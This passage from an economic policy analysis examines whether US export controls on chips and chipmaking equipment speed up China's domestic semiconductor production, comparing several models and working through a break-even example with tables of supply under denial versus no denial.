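The cases fit the part of Ansari's model about strict controls less well. The Soviet Union faced some of the longest and broadest controls in the table, yet they produced very little self-supply. Huawei's phone chip, the best evidence for acceleration, came while controls were strict on finished chips but still loose on the machines for making them. A model with a single measure of strictness will miss this difference. Ansari's summary is short, though, and the full model may well have more than one measure.

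Two other models show how much the conclusions depend on the assumptions. Park (2021), in *A Model of the Chip War*, argues that sanctions on a choke point encourage less productive firms to enter the market, and that they backfire unless existing and new firms cooperate almost fully. CXMT's costly, low-yield HBM looks like an example of such entry, and the surge in other countries' equipment sales to China looks like a failure to cooperate. *The Silicon Sword Hanging Over China's Head* uses a game in which the United States moves first and China responds, and concludes that Washington's lead in semiconductors lets it force difficult choices on China. These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because the first is about the long term and the second is about the use of current advantages.

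### A break-even example

A simple example shows how both can be right. Suppose a country imports 100 chips a year and makes 20, and its own output grows by 30 per cent a year. Denial ends the imports but raises that growth to 60 per cent, because home producers gain customers. If the first year is year 0, supply in year *t* is 100 + 20 × 1.3^*t* without denial and 20 × 1.6^*t* with it.

| Year | Supply without denial | Supply with denial | Total so far without denial | Total so far with denial |
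|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 20 | 120 | 20 |
| 1 | 126 | 32 | 246 | 52 |
| 2 | 134 | 51 | 380 | 103 |
| 3 | 144 | 82 | 524 | 185 |
| 4 | 157 | 131 | 681 | 316 |
| 5 | 174 | 210 | 855 | 526 |
| 6 | 197 | 336 | 1,052 | 861 |
| 7 | 225 | 537 | 1,277 | 1,398 |

Denial lowers yearly supply until year 5 and the running total until year 7. Because chips last several years, a country's compute depends on the running total as well as on what it made last year.

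The break-even dates depend heavily on how much growth the denial adds.

| Growth of home output under denial | Yearly supply overtakes in | Running total overtakes in |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (no change) | never | never |
| 35% | year 10 | year 14 |
| 40% | year 8 | year 11 |
| 50% | year 6 | year 9 |
| 60% | year 5 | year 7 |
| 80% | year 4 | year 6 |

Most other changes to the assumptions delay break-even. If a home-made chip does half the work of an imported one, the break-even years in the 60 per cent case become 6 and 9. If growth returns to 30 per cent after three years because the factories run out of machines, the years become 7 and 11. If purchases would also have grown by 30 per cent a year, which is modest for AI chips, the years become 9 and 11.

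Denying machines can also slow the growth of home output. At 20 per cent a year, home output reaches only 124 chips in year 10, compared with 376 without the denial, and the gap is still widening. The dispute over China is largely about which of these growth rates applies, and nobody has measured the net effect of the controls on the growth of SMIC's and CXMT's output.

Even people who agreed on the growth rate could disagree about the policy. In the 60 per cent case, the country has received less than half as many chips by the end of year 4 as it would have without the denial. In year 10 it makes nearly six times as many as it would otherwise have had. Denial therefore makes sense for a government that expects the first five years to be decisive, but not for one that worries about year 10. Rhodium Group's scenarios for China follow a similar pattern if strict controls cause its chip output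 to expand quickly, with China well behind in 2027 and level by 2030.

Sixty per cent growth for ten years would multiply output by 110, though, and few industries have grown that fast for that long without good access to equipment. Smaller effects are more likely, and they would put the break-even date so late that something else, such as a change in the technology or an end to the controls, could happen first. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, argues that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership, so the United States should pair narrow restrictions with steady investment in its own innovation. In the example, that investment matters because the denying country can move the frontier further away before the break-even date.
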